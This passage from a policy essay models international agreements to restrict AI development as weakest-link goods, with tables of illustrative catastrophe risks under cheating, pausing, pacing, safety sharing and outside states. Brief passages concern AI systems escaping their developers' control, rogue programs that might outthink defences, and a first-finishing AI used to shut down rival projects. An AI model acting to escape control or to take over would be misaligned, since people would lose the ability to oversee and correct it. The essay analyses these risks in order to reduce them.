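| B always tries, and succeeds half the time | 82% |

In this example, each extra ten percentage points in the chance of a successful violation lowers the chance of survival by about 2.7 points. Open collapse of the agreement could reduce it far more. If the agreement also had a 50% chance of breaking down into a race, roughly the AI Futures Project's estimate for ten years, the chance of joint survival would fall from 95% to 72%.

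An agreement could leave the world worse off than a race if secrecy made cheating more dangerous. The example gives a secret racer the same 30% risk as an open one, but a project that has to hide may have fewer safety researchers, no outside testers and a strong reason to hurry. If secrecy raised the secret racer's risk above 50%, certain cheating would be more dangerous than an open race between two projects at 30% each. If cheating were less than certain, that risk would have to be even higher for the agreement to be worse than the race. Even if successful cheating always caused a catastrophe, the agreement would be worse only if the chance of successful cheating were above about 49%. At a 5% chance, joint survival would still be above 91%.

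Governments care about more than survival. A state that cheats might avoid catastrophe and then dominate those that complied, and that outcome counts as a success in these figures. A state that fears domination as much as catastrophe would need the chance of successful cheating to be lower than the figures suggest.

### What a cheat can do with few chips and little time

The 30% figure applies to a cheat that succeeds in building a dangerous system, which a small project may not do. Gan assumes that quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research. At the same level of capability, a hidden project with one chip for every 200 in declared projects would therefore do its own research at about a fourteenth of their speed, taking more than a year to do what they do in a month.

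The declared projects' lead over a covert one helps most when they keep advancing, because they can study each new danger before the covert project reaches it. The lead helps less under a halt, when the covert project only has to pass a fixed level of capability.

Delay makes the world safer if people use the time. Gan assumes that a year of safety research at the pace of an ordinary racing programme multiplies the danger at every later level of capability by about 0.36. Suppose that an agreement held a cheat back for a year, and apply the same factor to the example:

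| What the cheat learns about safety during the year | Cheat's risk | Joint survival if it certainly succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 69% |
| Half as much as the racing programme would | 19% | 79% |
| As much as the racing programme would | 12% | 86% |

The factor is an assumption, and nobody has measured anything like it. Safety research might also depend on experiments with systems more capable than the agreement allows, in which case a year of waiting would produce less progress.

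### Making the weakest participant safer

The weakest participant's risk limits how safe an agreement can be, but that limit isn't fixed, because other countries can help lower the risk. On Anarchia, for example, a neighbour could help build up the lowest dike.

Gan's model gives some idea of how much this could matter. A leader and a follower both develop AI from the point at which it can automate machine learning engineering to the point at which it surpasses top human experts in every field. The follower races throughout. Both projects continue to the end, and a catastrophe in either one counts as global. The figures below are the chances of catastrophe:

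| What the leader does | Follower has weak safety research | Follower has equal safety research | Weak follower also adopts half the leader's safety progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races | 99% | 94% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months to do safety research | 94% | 62% | 47% |
| Paces itself throughout | 90% | 51% | 35% |

A leader that paces itself spends 7.7% of its compute on making AI more capable and 25% on safety, compared with 50% and 5% for a leader at full speed. "Weak" means that the follower learns about safety at half the leader's full-speed rate, and "equal" means at the full rate.

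These definitions explain why, in the table, adopting half of a racing leader's safety progress is no better than having equal safety research. The follower's own learning runs at half the full-speed rate, and the borrowed progress brings it up to exactly the full rate. A leader that paces itself learns about 1.6 times as fast as one that races, because it devotes more to safety. Half of that, added to the follower's own learning, comes to about 1.3 times the full-speed rate. The follower also benefits for longer, because the leader takes longer to finish.

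Pacing and sharing therefore depend on each other. If both countries race, better safety research by the follower lowers the chance of catastrophe by only five percentage points. If the leader paces itself but the follower learns slowly, it falls by nine points. Pacing and adoption together cut the chance of catastrophe from 99% to 35%.

Gan calls the inputs illustrative. One of them, a 75% chance that a single project developing at full speed causes a catastrophe, comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The calculation also models a country that restrains itself while its rival openly races with a national programme, with no agreement or hidden chips. This is a harsher test than a covert project with a small share of the world's compute. The percentages are not a forecast, but the order of the columns still gives a leader worried about a careless rival good reason to share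 what it knows about safety.

Published safety research can reach a cheating government before anyone detects the cheating, which is an advantage over inspection. But it only helps if the government uses it, and one hurrying to finish before inspectors arrive may skip any precaution that slows it down, even if it understands the danger well.

Some safety research would also help a cheating party develop AI faster. Blomquist and colleagues call this the safety-capability paradox. They think developers can separate test procedures, monitoring for harmful content, plans for handling incidents and shutdown mechanisms fairly cleanly from work on capability. Research on alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend) is harder to separate, and so are improvements in reliability, which make a system more useful as well as safer. An agreement could require parties to publish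 the work that is easier to separate and decide case by case about the rest. Companies that had to give their safety work away might do less of it, so governments would probably have to pay for it.

An agreement could go further and require safety research, which matters even if nobody cheats. In Gan's model, if both countries comply with a 24-month pause and then carry on to the end, the chance of catastrophe is still 79%, because the follower has learned about safety at half the normal rate. Better detection would not reduce this danger, because it comes from a participant that is complying fully.

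### Walls and rescuers

Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* raises a simple objection to the story of Anarchia. A resident worried about a neighbour's low dyke can build a wall around all of his own land. In the paper's example, two people share a square island, and each needs a dyke along two side-lengths of shore. If one of them also walls off the middle, he pays for three lengths, and together they build five instead of the four they would need if they cooperated. Private protection costs more, but it works whatever the neighbour does.

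The equivalent for AI is defence against a system that someone else has lost control of or misused. Better network security might contain a rogue program, and better vaccines and air filtering might blunt a biological attack. If such defences stopped half of the catastrophes a cheat would otherwise cause, the cheat's risk to the world would fall from 30% to 15%, and the chance of joint survival when one participant is certain to cheat would rise from 69% to 83%. The defences would probably work best against systems of limited ability, because a system that could outthink its opponents might find a way round any defence they built.

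A stronger kind of defence would be for one country to finish a safe and very capable AI first, then use it to stop dangerous projects everywhere else. That would make AI safety a best-shot good. Gan's main calculations assume something like this: whoever finishes first ends the danger from both projects. The alternative is that both projects run to the end, as in the previous table. The choice between these assumptions changes the chance of catastrophe enormously:

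| What the two countries do | First to finish ends the danger | Both projects run to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months, follower races | 29% | 94% |
| Leader paces itself throughout, follower races | 41% | 86% |
| Leader slows whenever its own monthly risk reaches a ceiling, follower races | 97% | 99% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

(The leader in the third row spends 5% of its compute on capability, slightly less than before.)

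Under the more hopeful assumption, a careless follower matters only until the leader finishes. Gan states that this is an assumption, not a result of the model. It is also uncomfortable for an agreement between rivals, because a country able to shut down every other AI project would have the dominance that the others feared.

The fourth row shows that some kinds of restraint can increase the global risk. If the leader caps its own monthly risk and has no rival, its chance of causing a catastrophe falls from 75% to 65%. If a rival is racing, the same cap raises the global chance from 80% to 97%. The cap slows the leader late in development, when systems are most dangerous, and gives the follower time to catch up with an equally dangerous system and worse safety. The simple multiplication above missed this effect because it treated each party's risk as independent of what the other did. A country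 that restrains itself needs to know whether its rival is racing and, if so, when to slow down as well as how much.

### States outside the agreement

A state that never signed can also cause a catastrophe, and the same multiplication applies. If an outsider had a 5% risk of causing one, the chance of joint survival in the main example would fall from 95% to about 90%. The outsider wouldn't be cheating, and inspectors would have no right to enter its data centres.

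Most states outside the agreement wouldn't matter at first, because few have the minimum compute needed to build dangerous AI. But better algorithms lower that minimum every year, so a state that is harmless when the agreement begins could later become its weakest link. Developers might also move to a country with looser rules, which Blomquist and colleagues call regulatory flight, so a small state could become important without building anything itself.

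The Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, shows how an agreement can bring outsiders in. Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, explains that once enough countries had signed, the protocol imposed trade sanctions on those that refused to comply. Each new member made staying out more expensive. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change limited emissions only in the 38 wealthiest countries, which left more than 150 others free to benefit without contributing. Anomaly adds that Montreal had an easier task, because cheap substitutes existed for the chemicals it banned.

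Members of an AI agreement could use access to chips in the same way, by selling them only to countries that joined. They could also offer members the use of approved AI systems, so that countries that gave up training their own would still have access to AI. These incentives might persuade a state that depends on imported chips, but they wouldn't persuade the United States or China. If either country stayed out, the agreement would leave out one of the two largest sources of risk.

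Payments may persuade a reluctant country where penalties don't. In *Coalition Formation to Provide Public Goods under Weakest-link Technology*, Caparrós and Finus model countries deciding whether to join an agreement on a pure weakest-link good, whose level depends on the smallest contribution. Identical countries don't need an agreement, because each already has reason to match the others. If countries differ and can't pay one another, no stable agreement achieves more than they would separately, because the least interested country sets the level. If the more interested countries can pay that country to do more, an agreement that improves on this outcome becomes stable.

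Discouragingly, the model also implies that an agreement is most stable when countries differ in ways that leave the least to gain from it. The model leaves out secret cheating, so a country that accepts payment always does what it was paid to do. For AI, the payment might be money, chips or help with safety research. Chips would be the riskiest, because a recipient that later broke the agreement could train on them.
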